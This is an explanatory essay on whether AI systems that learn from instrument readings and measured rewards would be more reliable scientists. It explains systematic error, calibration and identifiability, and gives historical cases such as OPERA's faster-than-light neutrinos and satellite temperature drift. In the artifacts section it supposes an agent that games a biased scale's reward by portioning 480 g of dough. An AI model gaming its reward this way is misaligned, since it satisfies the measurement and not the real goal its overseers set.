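# Would AI systems that learn directly from instruments be more reliable scientists?

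## What does learning directly from instruments mean, and why might it help?

An AI system learns directly from instruments when its developers train it on the output of scientific equipment, or reward it according to that output, instead of relying on human writing and judgement. Most AI systems that answer scientific questions today are large language models. Their developers train them to predict the next word across trillions of words of web pages, books and papers, and then refine them with examples and ratings from people. Such a model has learned about chemistry mostly from what people have written about it. An *instrument reading* is the number, spectrum or image that an instrument produces before anyone interprets it, such as a temperature or a microscope picture of stained cells. Since about 2025, a number of researchers and start-ups have argued that AI should learn science from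 readings and experiments, to avoid learning the mistakes in what people write.

The best-known version of this argument comes from David Silver, known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a numerical reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that a system built to imitate human thinking may inherit its fallacies. A system trained on the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the experts of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. The paper argues that an agent needs grounding in real-world data to overturn such habits of thought, and that without it the agent becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Silver and Sutton have since founded companies on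 the idea. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence has a reported valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), and Sutton's Oak Lab aims to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us" (Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*).

Another company, Periodic Labs, is applying this argument in the laboratory. Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind, founded it to make new materials with robots that mix and heat powders. "Nature is our RL [reinforcement learning] environment," Fedus says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. Midha (2025), writing for the company's lead investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further. He writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that once you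 have predicted a material's properties and then made it, "you know definitively whether you were right".

Lila Sciences, a start-up with its own automated laboratories, objects mainly to training AI on internet data. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Beam, told Tech Brew (2025) that "internet data is only going to get you so far", and in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* he compared some of it to food that gives you reflux. In *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence*, Beam (2026) recommends training on scientific knowledge instead, which he describes as "verified through physical reality".

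### Three practices under one name

These advocates run together several things that can happen separately, and each could affect reliability in its own way.

One meaning is training a model on instrument readings. When X-rays strike a crystal, they scatter into a pattern of peaks whose positions depend on the spacing between the atoms, so the pattern can be used to identify the material. Periodic took a model with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and trained it further on data from its own laboratory to interpret such patterns. The result, Periodic Neon, came out in September 2026 and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 about an interview with Fedus.

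Rewarding a system with measurements is a different approach, in which the model proposes something, a laboratory makes and tests it, and the measured result raises or lowers the model's score. Lila Sciences' *LILA's ADVANCED AI* describes the company's laboratories as a verifier that supplies the reward signal. Silver and Sutton use the term *grounded reward* for a training signal that comes from measured consequences in the world rather than a person's opinion. For instance, an agent working on global warming could be rewarded based on observed carbon dioxide levels. The model need never process a raw reading. It may receive only a single number that software has computed from the reading, so the reward is only as good as that computation.

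How grounded a reward is also depends on where the number comes from. For an agent searching for stronger materials, Silver and Sutton suggest measurements from a materials simulator. But a simulator calculates strength from equations that people chose, so the reward still passes human theory on to the agent. Periodic's founders are stricter. Cubuk says in Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026) that theory and simulation are not enough for solid-state physics, and Fedus treats the experiment as the ground truth that corrects a faulty simulator.

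Finally, a system can choose and run experiments. In an *autonomous laboratory*, software picks the experiments, robots carry them out and software interprets the results. Early in 2026, OpenAI connected an agent to the robotic laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to work on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. Scientific American reports that over several rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the agent cut the cost of production by 40 percent compared with a published benchmark. A system that controls the experiments can change one ingredient, hold the rest fixed and measure the difference, which it can't do with an archive of old data.

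The Ginkgo agent had learned the literature on protein synthesis before it ran any reactions. This is typical. Periodic plans for its models to read papers and run simulations as well as use the laboratory. Even AlphaProof, the theorem-proving program that Silver and Sutton present as a model of learning from experience, started from around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians before it generated a hundred million more. So learning directly from instruments, as companies are carrying it out, mostly means correcting a text-trained system against measurements, and hardly anyone trains an AI on measurements alone.

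### Which errors of text-trained systems could this remove?

The largest gap in the scientific literature may be that it rarely reports failures. Fedus points out that nearly everything a reader finds online worked, which makes it a badly skewed sample. If a hundred laboratories try a recipe that does nothing, using a test that gives a false positive one time in twenty, about five will get a positive result and publish it, and the other ninety-five will move on. A model that learns from the published record then has five successes out of five, while a model that learns from every run has five out of a hundred, which is what a useless recipe should produce. Periodic's launch statement, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), lists "valuable negative results which are seldom published" among the reasons for building laboratories.

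The published numbers are often poor too. One of Periodic's engineers looked up reported values of a single physical property and found that they spanned many orders of magnitude. Cubuk says the published values of formation enthalpy, the energy involved in assembling atoms into a compound, are so noisy that a model trained on them cannot predict the next one. Part of the problem is missing detail, so two groups can run what looks like the same experiment and get different results. Fedus says in 机器之心 that the words "we synthesised this material" leave out a million degrees of freedom. A laboratory that fixes and records the conditions can narrow the spread in these values, which a model trained on them can at best reproduce.

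Copying makes errors in text harder to detect. If an author mistypes a melting point and a review article, a textbook and forty websites repeat it, the training text contains the wrong number forty-three times. Nothing in the text shows that all forty-three come from one measurement, so the repetition looks like confirmation. Measuring the melting point again would reveal the error in an afternoon.

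Wrong theories spread in much the same way, because textbooks give the accepted view far more space than its rivals. Silver and Sutton worry most about this kind of error, and they are right that people escaped earlier errors by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising. But their Newtonian example is weaker evidence than they would like. Readings can overturn a theory only if the instrument is precise enough to detect the disagreement, and the clocks and telescopes of the 1720s were too coarse to show where Newton's mechanics breaks down. An agent that had learned from those instruments alone would have had no reason to prefer another theory.

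Developers commonly refine a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer, training a second model to predict those preferences, and then training the first to score well with the second. Fedus, who helped to build ChatGPT this way, says that such reward models capture style, intent and form but are insensitive to whether an answer is correct. Raters can also mark down a good idea because it seems strange. Silver and Sutton say that relying on raters sets a ceiling, because an agent cannot discover strategies better than those its raters can appreciate. By contrast, the measured strength of an alloy does not depend on whether anyone liked the proposal for making it.

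All of this is true, and it is the strongest part of the case. Training on more text does not solve the problem, because the text leaves out experiments that nobody wrote up. Cubuk also argues that although more training data improves performance even on tasks unlike that data, the improvement can be so slow that reaching the goal would take centuries, so it is better to collect data on the thing you care about. The protein-structure program AlphaFold supports this argument, since it learned from decades of structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment. But specialists had interpreted and curated those structures first, so AlphaFold was not learning from raw readings.

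Periodic has found that instrument readings still need some human description. According to 机器之心, Fedus considers a twenty-year-old set of simulation data nearly worthless on its own, because nobody can tell what its makers were trying to do or whether the result was a success. The company wants the hypothesis, procedure and outcome together. It tried having its scientists wear cameras around the laboratory, which they disliked, and settled on voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

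### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the proposal is that learning from instruments removes error, because contact with nature will correct whatever a system wrongly inherits from people and enough data will correct any remaining errors. The weak version is that this kind of learning removes some errors, including those listed above, but leaves others, particularly those that arise in the instrument or between its reading and a conclusion.

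Midha's "definitively" expresses the strong claim, and Cubuk comes close to it in The Cognitive Revolution, where he says that a signal from measured properties is "hard to hack", unlike the signals used in other ways of training language models. Academic supporters tend to be more careful. In *Embodied Science*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue for closing the loop between AI and the laboratory, and say that instruments, not datasets, generate scientific evidence. But they include traces of drift and failure in what instruments generate, and they want systems that can re-measure and recalibrate when something looks wrong. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program can easily check a candidate solution, with biomedicine, where feedback is late and noisy and each test is only partially informative. Periodic's routine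 fits the weak claim better than its investor's wording does. Fedus describes calibrating the laboratory data and checking them against simulations and published papers, which would be unnecessary if the data gave a definitive answer.

If the strong claim is true, more robots and more readings will be enough to make an AI scientist more reliable. If only the weak claim is true, making it reliable will also take something else.

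Suppose a kitchen scale reads 20 g heavy. A cook weighs a 500 g bag of flour on it five times and gets 519, 522, 520, 518 and 521 g. The small, unpredictable differences between readings are *random error*. Averaging reduces it, so the cook can soon be confident of a figure very near 520 g. The extra 20 g is *systematic error*, or *bias*. It shifts every reading in the same direction, so more weighings would only make the cook more confident in the wrong weight.

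Suppose the cook's scale reads 20 g too high and the cook logs every weight for a year. Every ingredient in the log, even a pinch of saffron, will be listed at 20 g or more, and a program that learned from the log might conclude that no ingredient can weigh less. Such a pattern is an *artifact*, meaning that it comes from the instrument or the processing rather than from the thing under study. A grounded reward does not protect against artifacts. An agent rewarded when the scale shows 500 g will learn to portion out 480 g of dough and will receive the full reward every time.

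The cook has two remedies. A *control* is a comparison run that shows what the instrument reports when the effect is known to be absent or present. Here, the empty scale reads 20 g, which exposes the fault. *Calibration* means comparing the instrument with known inputs to learn how its readings relate to true values. If a 200 g reference weight reads 220 g, the scale is wrong, but it could be adding either 20 g or 10% to every reading. A 500 g reference weight separates the two, since it will read 520 g in the first case and 550 g in the second. For both remedies, the cook has to know independently of the scale that the pan is empty or that the reference weight is 200 g, and the year's log does not contain that information.

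The published literature, though messy, has one advantage over data from a single lab. Its results come from many instruments, and where the instruments' errors differ, the results disagree, which is at least a sign that something is wrong. If a well-run lab relies on one miscalibrated instrument, its data can all share the same error and still agree with each other.

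## Why does more data not remove a systematic error?

Some short algebra shows why more readings from a miscalibrated instrument do not remove its error. Write a reading as

y = x + b + e

where x is the true value, b is the bias and e is the random error, which averages zero over many readings and has a typical size σ, its standard deviation.

Now average n readings. Each contains the same x and the same b, so the average is x + b + ē, where ē is the average of the n random errors. It misses the true value by b + ē, and the square of that miss is b² + 2bē + ē². Over many repetitions of the whole exercise, the middle term averages zero, because ē does. The last term averages σ²/n, because independent random errors partly cancel. That leaves

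mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Only the second part contains n. Here is what happens when b = 0.5 and σ = 1, with the square root of the mean squared error as the typical error:

| Readings averaged (n) | b² | σ²/n | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.2501 | 0.50 |

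Suppose each reading has a random error with standard deviation σ = 1, and the instrument has a systematic error of 0.5. Averaging n readings reduces the random part to σ/√n but leaves the systematic part unchanged. The first few readings help a lot, but at four the two parts are equal, and further readings bring little improvement. After 10,000 readings, the standard error of the average is 0.01, but the average is still off by about 0.5.

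The stated margin also becomes less reliable with more readings. Scientists often report an average plus or minus two standard errors. With 16 readings, that margin is 0.5 and covers the true value about half the time. With 100 readings, it is 0.2 and almost never covers the true value. *A critical review of statistical calibration/prediction models handling data inconsistency* (2016) describes the limiting case, in which the shared bias is much larger than the random error and N readings carry the statistical weight of one.

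The scatter of the readings doesn't reveal a systematic error either. JCGM (2008), the committee behind the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty, works through twenty temperature readings that average 100.14 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.49 °C and a standard error of 0.33 °C. If the thermometer had read 2 °C higher throughout, the average would have been 102.14 °C and the other two figures would not have changed. JCGM acknowledges that an unrecognised systematic effect adds to the error of a result but cannot be included in its stated uncertainty.

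### Why a learner cannot find the bias in the readings

A more capable learner might seem able to work out b from the readings. To see why it can't, take any number c, add it to the true value and subtract it from the bias:

y = (x + c) + (b − c) + e

If the true value rises and the instrument's offset falls by the same amount, the readings don't change, and neither does any average, histogram or correlation computed from them. The cook's bag of flour averaged 520 g, but its true weight could be 500 g if the scale reads 20 g high, 520 g if the scale is accurate, or 560 g if the scale reads 40 g low. The observed readings are equally probable in all three cases.

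Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind could determine it. Here the sum x + b is identifiable, but x and b separately are not. A larger or much more intelligent model would face the same limit, because it lies in the data. A learner can still produce an answer by assuming, say, that scales are usually about right, which gives 520 g. But only the assumption favors that answer over the other two, and another thousand weighings would not test it. *Systematic Errors*, a guide for physicists, concludes that if a bias is unknown and unsuspected, "one can by definition do nothing about it", and that the hope lies in consistency checks that might reveal a discrepancy.

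### Several objects on several instruments

Measuring many things on many instruments supplies such checks, and it helps a good deal. Let x_i be the true value of object i and b_j the bias of instrument j, and leave out the random error, since averaging can deal with it. Each reading is then y_ij = x_i + b_j. Suppose three instruments, P, Q and R, each measure three objects:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
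| Object A | 11 | 9 | 16 |
| Object B | 14 | 12 | 19 |
| Object C | 19 | 17 | 24 |

In every column, B exceeds A by 3 and C exceeds A by 8. In every row, Q reads 2 lower than P and R reads 5 higher than P. So the table determines all the differences between objects and between instruments. With nine readings and only six unknowns, it also appears to have more than enough data to determine everything else.

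It isn't enough, because several complete solutions reproduce all nine readings exactly:

| Assumption | A, B, C | Biases of P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|
| P is accurate | 11, 14, 19 | 0, −2, +5 |
| The three biases average zero | 12, 15, 20 | −1, −3, +4 |
| B is a reference object worth 13 | 10, 13, 18 | +1, −1, +6 |

Moving from one row to another adds a constant to every object's value and subtracts the same constant from every instrument's error. Knowing the true value of one object determines which row is correct. If B is 13, then P reads 1 too high, so A must be 10 and C 18.

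Astronomers face the same problem with large datasets. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey photographed about a quarter of the sky. In *An Improved Photometric Calibration of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey Imaging Data*, Padmanabhan, Schlegel and colleagues calibrated its camera by comparing repeated observations of the same stars, including 36.5 million observations of 11.7 million stars in one colour filter. This made brightnesses consistent to about 1% across the survey in four of its five filters. But astronomers measure brightness on a logarithmic scale, so a camera that loses a fixed fraction of the light adds a constant to every reading, as in the table. Adding the same constant to every reading left the fit equally good, so the absolute scale had to come from a single standard star.

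The measurements in the table also have to be connected. If P and Q had measured only A and B, and R had measured only C, nothing would connect the two groups. Each would have its own free constant, so a reference value for B would not help determine C. Padmanabhan and colleagues also list this problem. The survey's normal scans overlapped too little, so the astronomers added a grid of long, fast scans to link every part of the sky to every other.

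Instruments can differ in scale as well as offset, which adds another unknown to the calibration. In *Astrometric calibration and performance of the Dark Energy Camera* (2017), a paper on star positions, any stretch applied to the whole map fits the data equally well until reference stars determine it.

For more than a century, the kilogram was defined, by an arbitrary choice, as the mass of one metal cylinder, the International Prototype of the Kilogram. Scientists compared it with its official copies at long intervals, and according to the US standards agency NIST, most of the copies gained mass relative to the prototype. Scientists could not tell from these comparisons whether the copies had grown heavier or the prototype had grown lighter. Because the prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, the change was officially in the copies.

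### What a model trained on readings learns

Suppose developers train a model to predict an instrument's next reading and penalise it by the square of its error. The prediction with the smallest expected penalty is the average reading, x + b, where x is the true value and b is the instrument's bias, so the best-trained model's predictions include the bias. If b = 0.5 and the random error has a standard deviation of σ = 1, predicting x + b gives a mean squared error of 1, all of it from unpredictable random error. Predicting x gives 1.25. Training would therefore push a model that started out predicting x towards x + b.

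Developers usually check a model on data they kept out of training. If those data come from the same instrument, they contain the same bias b, and the model that has absorbed the bias gets the best score. Its test error would be just as low for any value of b. Developers can learn more by testing the model on another instrument. If the second instrument has a bias of −0.5, the model's mean squared error there rises to 2, against 1.25 for a model that predicts the true value. But if both instruments have the same bias, this test won't reveal it.

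Giving a model more inputs doesn't necessarily remove a systematic error. *From Garbage to Gold* (2026), a theoretical paper on prediction from messy data, shows that combining many error-prone inputs can overcome their separate errors, but that when the errors have a common cause, such as a shared instrument artifact, the combination converges on the shared bias. The paper also argues that a flexible enough model could in principle learn the common cause as an extra hidden variable. That could improve its predictions, but the variable would not be labeled as an instrument fault. When several instruments observe the same objects, a model can go further and learn to separate the instruments' effects from the objects' properties, as Audenaert, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2025) attempt with simulated starlight in *Causal Foundation Models*. Even then, a constant offset common to all the instruments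 would remain undetermined.

A constant bias cancels when someone compares two readings from the same instrument, so a laboratory that ranks a thousand alloys on one machine can rank them correctly even if every measured strength is wrong. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that studies of how galaxies cluster can tolerate an error in the absolute scale, as long as the relative scale is good. The bias matters when a result has to be compared with a value from outside the instrument. Suppose a thermometer reads 3 kelvin too high and a laboratory is searching for superconductors that work in liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin. If the best candidate has a true transition temperature of 76 kelvin, the laboratory will still rank it first, but will measure 79 kelvin and wrongly conclude that it works in liquid nitrogen.

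### What can break the tie

Separating x from b requires information that the readings do not contain. There are several ways to supply it, and each relies on an assumption that more readings of the same kind cannot check.

The most direct way to find a systematic error is to measure something whose value is already known. *How to Incorporate Systematic Effects into Parameter Determination* (2023) treats this calibration as a "subsidiary measurement" alongside the main experiment. More data can then reduce the bias, but only if they are readings of the reference. If each reading has a random error of σ = 1, four readings of the reference give a correction with an uncertainty of 0.5, and any error in that correction shifts every later result in the same direction. As JCGM notes, a random error in one measurement can become a systematic error in the next. Ten thousand readings of the reference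 would reduce the uncertainty to 0.01, but extra readings of the sample would not reduce it. The method assumes that the reference's stated value is right and that the instrument has the same bias for the reference and the sample.

Calibrating sensors against a wrong reference can give them all a large error. In *Reference-free Calibration in Sensor Networks*, Rajan, van Schaijk and colleagues (2018) placed five carbon dioxide sensors together in an office for a working week. One had been calibrated in a laboratory, and the team judged the others against it. When they adjusted all the sensors to match the calibrated one, the other four were off by 20 to 24 parts per million on average. When they adjusted them to match the worst sensor, all five had the same average error of 527 parts per million. At night, when the empty office should have been at roughly the outdoor level of 410, these adjusted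 sensors read around 1,000.

A second instrument can also help if its faults are independent of the first's. Disagreement between them reveals a fault, although it does not show which instrument has it. Agreement suggests that both biases are small, because otherwise two unrelated faults would have to match. The assumption of independence is easier to defend when the instruments work on different principles. For example, BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, organised a comparison of methods for realising the kilogram. Six laboratories used Kibble balances, which set a weight against an electromagnetic force, one used a joule balance, and two used silicon spheres, whose mass follows from the number of atoms they contain. A badly aligned coil in a balance does not affect the spacing of atoms in a silicon crystal.

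Deliberately changing the configuration can expose a bias even without a reference. On the scale that reads 20 g high, the cook gets 520 g for one bag, 330 g for another and 830 g for both together. The separate readings add up to 850 g, which includes the scale's offset twice, while the joint reading includes it once, so the offset is 20 g. This assumes that the scale adds the same amount whatever the load. If it had instead read 10% high, the joint reading would have equalled the sum of the other two, and the error would have gone undetected. The calculation also needs the joint weighing, which an archive of single weighings lacks.

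Finally, a trusted physical law can supply the missing equation. Suppose a surveyor measures the angles of a triangle as 61°, 62° and 63°, which add up to 186°. The total should be 180°, so the surveyor can infer that the instrument adds 2° to each angle, assuming that the bias is constant and the ground is flat.

When the physical law is complicated, the source of an error is harder to identify. *Learning Data-Driven Surrogate and Correction Models for Satellite Observations* (Buono, Hollborn et al., 2026) describes a neural network trained only on the gap between satellite measurements and the output of a physical model of how radiation passes through the atmosphere. Combining the two did better than either the physical model alone or a network that learned everything from data. But according to the paper's own analysis, the gap mixes errors in the instrument, errors in the physical model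 and mismatches of scale between the two. The network learns to predict the total, so its accuracy does not show how much of the total comes from the satellite.

### Would enough different instruments average the biases out?

An advocate of learning from instruments could reply that nobody proposes relying on one scale. Across thousands of instruments of many kinds, some will read high and others low, so the biases should average out just as random errors do. This is the best reply available to the strong claim, and it is sometimes correct.

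Suppose each instrument has an independent bias with a typical size of 0.5, equally likely to be positive or negative. If m instruments take n readings each, the mean squared error of the overall average is 0.25/m + σ²/(mn), where σ is the standard deviation of the random error in a single reading. Ten thousand readings from one instrument leave a typical error of 0.5, while the same number spread over a hundred instruments leaves about 0.05. Using more instruments therefore reduces the error far more than repeating readings on one.

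Now suppose that part of each bias is common to all the instruments. Let the common part have a typical size of 0.3 and each instrument's own part 0.4. These combine to 0.5, so any single instrument is exactly as good as before. The common part, however, passes through the average untouched:

| Instruments | Readings from each | Typical error, independent biases | Typical error, partly shared biases |
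|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

In the last column, ten thousand instruments are no more accurate than a hundred, and either group is less accurate than three independent instruments would be. An analyst would have trouble noticing this. The hundred instruments disagree with each other by about 0.4, so someone who treated them as independent would report an uncertainty of about 0.04, when the typical error is 0.30. The shared part of the error corresponds to the constant that stayed free in the table of three objects, and adding more columns never determines that constant.

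Instruments often share a reference standard. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors, all calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. If the ten are wired in series and their errors are treated as independent, the calculated uncertainty of the total is 0.32 ohm, because independent errors partly cancel. The correct uncertainty is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten in the same direction.

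A much larger case comes from astronomy. The Dark Energy Survey's final catalogue contains 669 million objects, and its brightness measurements are uniform across the sky to about two thousandths of a magnitude, the unit astronomers use for brightness (Bechtol, Sevilla-Noarbe and colleagues, *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, 2025). According to *The Dark Energy Survey Data Release 2* (2021), which covers the images behind that catalogue, the absolute brightness scale depends on one star, C26202. When a newer reference spectrum for that star replaced the old one, its calculated brightness changed by a few to several thousandths of a magnitude, which shifted the correction for every object in the survey. Changing one star's reference data therefore shifted the scale by at least as much as the unevenness remaining across hundreds of millions of measurements.

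Shared design and software can do the same. A hundred sensors of one model may all read high in humid air, and a hundred different microscopes may send their images through one program that subtracts too much background. A company that equips ten laboratories with identical machines and one analysis pipeline, the cheap and sensible way to build them, ends up closer to the last column than to the one before it.

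Rajan and colleagues tried the averaging assumption in their office. They assumed that the five sensors' faults cancelled out, instead of choosing one sensor as the reference. The errors were between 42 and 46 parts per million, about twice those from the good reference and far below the 527 from the bad one. They attribute this to the good sensors outnumbering the bad ones, but say they cannot prove that the assumption is always the best choice.

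*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) studies errors in datasets that AI developers extract from scientific papers. Correct values from other sources outnumber independent errors, but if every extraction misreads the same unit convention, the wrong values can outnumber the right ones. No purely statistical method can then separate them, so the paper uses physics or *provenance*, the record of where each value came from. Physics helps when, for example, a cluster of values differs from the rest by exactly a factor of two, the ratio between two conventions for writing shear strain. Provenance lets an analyst group the readings by standard, manufacturer and software version. Comparing the groups can reveal a fault in some of them, but not one that they all share.

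## How have faulty instruments misled scientists, and how were the faults found?

The examples in the previous section had constant biases of known size. In a working laboratory, nobody knows the size of a bias, and it can change when someone moves a cable. Five cases, from ozone measurements in the 1980s to a radio telescope in 2015, show how careful teams came to trust a wrong number and what changed their minds.

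### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, had travelled faster than light. OPERA timed them over the 730 km from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner.

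The team gave this figure a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 ns and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 ns, or about 10 ns combined. The early arrival was therefore six times its uncertainty, and particle physicists usually require five times before claiming a discovery. The team had reason for some confidence. It had surveyed the distance to within 20 cm, Swiss and German metrology institutes had calibrated and checked the link between the clocks at the two ends, and the analysts had hidden the result from themselves until they had settled their method. The team offered no theoretical explanation in its paper and said it would keep looking for unknown systematic effects.

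The fault was in an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried a time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to OPERA's master clock underground. In July 2006 the team measured the signal's travel time as 40,996 ± 1 ns, and a portable atomic clock gave the same figure in 2007. When the team measured it again in December 2011, the travel time had grown by 73 ns. By mid-February 2012 they had traced the difference to a cable that was not fully plugged in. Less light reached the device that turned each flash into an electrical pulse, so the pulse took longer to reach the level at which the clock registered it. The clock therefore ran about 73 ns late and recorded every neutrino's arrival too early.

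The investigation also found that the oscillator that kept time between synchronising signals ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, an error that grew to 74 ns by the end of each 0.6-second cycle. This made some neutrinos look late, which hid part of the cable's effect. After the team corrected for both faults, the neutrinos were 6.5 ns early, with uncertainties of about 7 ns (statistical) and 8 ns (systematic), which is consistent with travel at the speed of light.

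Before finding the faulty cable connection, the team tested its result with a different beam. Neutrinos from the normal beam could have left CERN at any moment in a 10,500 ns pulse, so the analysts had to match thousands of arrivals to the shape of the pulse. In October and November 2011, CERN instead sent bursts about 3 ns long, so each neutrino could be traced to its own burst. Twenty neutrinos were enough to time the trip to within 3.7 ns. This test could expose a mistake in the matching but not the bad connection, because the new time stamps depended on the same fibre and contained the same 73 ns error.

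To learn when the connection had failed, physicists used cosmic rays. Another detector, LVD, is about 160 m from OPERA in the same underground laboratory. In one direction the mountain is thin enough to let in horizontal muons, heavier relatives of the electron that cosmic rays produce, and some of these pass through both detectors. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found 306 of them in about 1,200 days of shared running. The difference between the two detectors' time stamps changed by 73 ± 9 ns in August 2008 and changed back after December 2011. This comparison did not depend on CERN or the 730 km distance, and it showed that the bad connection had affected all three years of neutrino data. Evidence of the fault had been accumulating in the two detectors' archives during that time. Physicists had first compared those archives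 to study large cosmic-ray showers.

A system trained only on OPERA's time stamps from 2009 to 2011 would have concluded that neutrinos arrived 60 ns earlier than light would have. The best reason for doubt came from outside OPERA's data. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987, though at much lower energies, had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. The discrepancy that appeared in OPERA's data was over ten thousand times larger.

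### A satellite record that cooled because the satellites moved

Since late 1978, weather satellites have carried receivers that measure microwaves emitted by oxygen in the air, which grow stronger as the air warms. John Christy and Roy Spencer, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, used these readings to build a long record of atmospheric temperature. For years it showed the lower atmosphere over the tropics cooling relative to the ground. Climate models did not predict this, so either the models or the ground thermometers seemed to be wrong.

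Analysts calculated the temperature of the lower atmosphere by taking the satellite's readings of the air almost directly below it and subtracting a share of its slanted readings from towards the edge of the scan, which come mostly from higher air. But drag from the thin air at the satellite's altitude gradually lowers its orbit. From a lower orbit, the slanted views meet the atmosphere at a steeper angle and reach slightly lower, warmer air. Subtracting these warmer readings gives a colder result, so the calculated temperature falls as the satellite sinks, even if the air stays the same. Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel identified this error in 1998, and correcting for it raised the global trend by about 0.12 °C per decade. Christy and Spencer replied that two other effects, one of them related to the time of day of the measurements, largely cancelled the correction.

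The orbits of most of these satellites drift, so the local time at which they pass over a given place changes over the years (Mears and Wentz, 2017, *Cross-Calibrating Satellite Microwave Sounders and the Influence of the Diurnal Cycle*). If a satellite that used to cross the equator at two in the afternoon now crosses at five, its readings will show cooling, because the air cools late in the day.

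To correct for the drift, analysts need to know how temperature varies over the day. The Huntsville group tried to estimate this from the satellite's own measurements. On the northbound half of an orbit, the views to the right of the track cover places where the local time is slightly later than on the left, so the difference between the two sides should reveal the daily cycle. This method needs no outside information, but a slight tilt of the satellite also produces a difference between left and right. Carl Mears and Wentz calculated that the method works only if any steady tilt is less than a tenth of what the satellite's specifications allow, and they suspected that tilt explained some of the group's odd results.

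In 2005, Mears and Wentz published their own time-of-day correction in *Science*. In the tropics it had the opposite sign to the Huntsville group's. With the new correction, the lower atmosphere over the tropics had warmed, in agreement with the surface. Christy and Spencer's record changed as well. *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*, a summary from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), gives the revised global trends from four groups as 0.12 (Huntsville), 0.19 (Mears and Wentz), 0.20 and 0.24 °C per decade. The highest trend is twice the lowest, although all four groups started from the same family of satellites. That spread is a better guide to the real uncertainty than a margin that one group calculates for its own method.

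Weather balloons did not settle the matter because they had biases of their own. According to the Swiss summary, these biases caused part of the disagreement with surface measurements. The new correction also had a weakness, because Mears and Wentz took the daily cycle in earlier versions of their record from a climate model. This made the record a less independent test of climate models.

An AI system trained only on the satellite microwave readings would have underestimated how much the lower atmosphere was warming. The measured strength of oxygen's microwave emissions depends on the satellite's altitude and the time of day it passes overhead, but the readings include neither.

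### An ocean that cooled when the instruments changed

*Recent cooling of the upper ocean* (Lyman, Willis and Johnson, 2006) reported that the top 750 m of the world's oceans had lost (3.2 ± 1.1) × 10²² joules of heat between 2003 and 2005, about a fifth of the heat the upper ocean had gained since 1955. The paper suggested that the Earth might have lost the heat to space.

Their uncertainty described how well scattered thermometers represent a whole ocean. To estimate it, they used satellite maps of sea surface height, which cover almost everywhere. Sea height follows heat content fairly closely, because water expands as it warms. For each year, they kept only the parts of the map where a thermometer had been and measured how far the resulting average was from the average of the full map. By this test the network was the best it had ever been, and its error had fallen by a factor of three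 since 2002. The improvement came from Argo, a new fleet of floats that drift at depth, rise to the surface every ten days and transmit a profile of temperature and salinity.

The floats were one of two sources of error. A float calculates its depth from water pressure, and a small share of them had faulty pressure readings, which assigned temperatures to the wrong depths and made the ocean look too cold. The other source was expendable bathythermographs, cheap probes that ships drop into the sea and never recover, which gave warmer readings than other instruments. Willis (2008) describes the float error as large but confined to a few instruments, and the probe error as smaller but much more common.

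The two errors could create a false trend even if both stayed constant, because the mixture of instruments was changing. Suppose every probe reads 0.05 °C too warm and every float is accurate. If probes supply 80% of the profiles in one year, the average is 0.04 °C too high. Two years later, when they supply 40%, it is 0.02 °C too high. The record shows a cooling of 0.02 °C in an ocean whose temperature has not changed. The climate blog RealClimate (2007) described this as a switch between "differently-biased observing systems".

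The team had tested whether the change of instruments caused the cooling. They recalculated the heat content without any floats and still found cooling, though it was weaker and had much wider error bars. Floats alone also showed cooling. The team took this as a sign that the change was not to blame. But both sets of data were faulty, because one still contained the warm probes and the other the cold floats. They agreed only because these two unrelated faults happened to produce false cooling in both.

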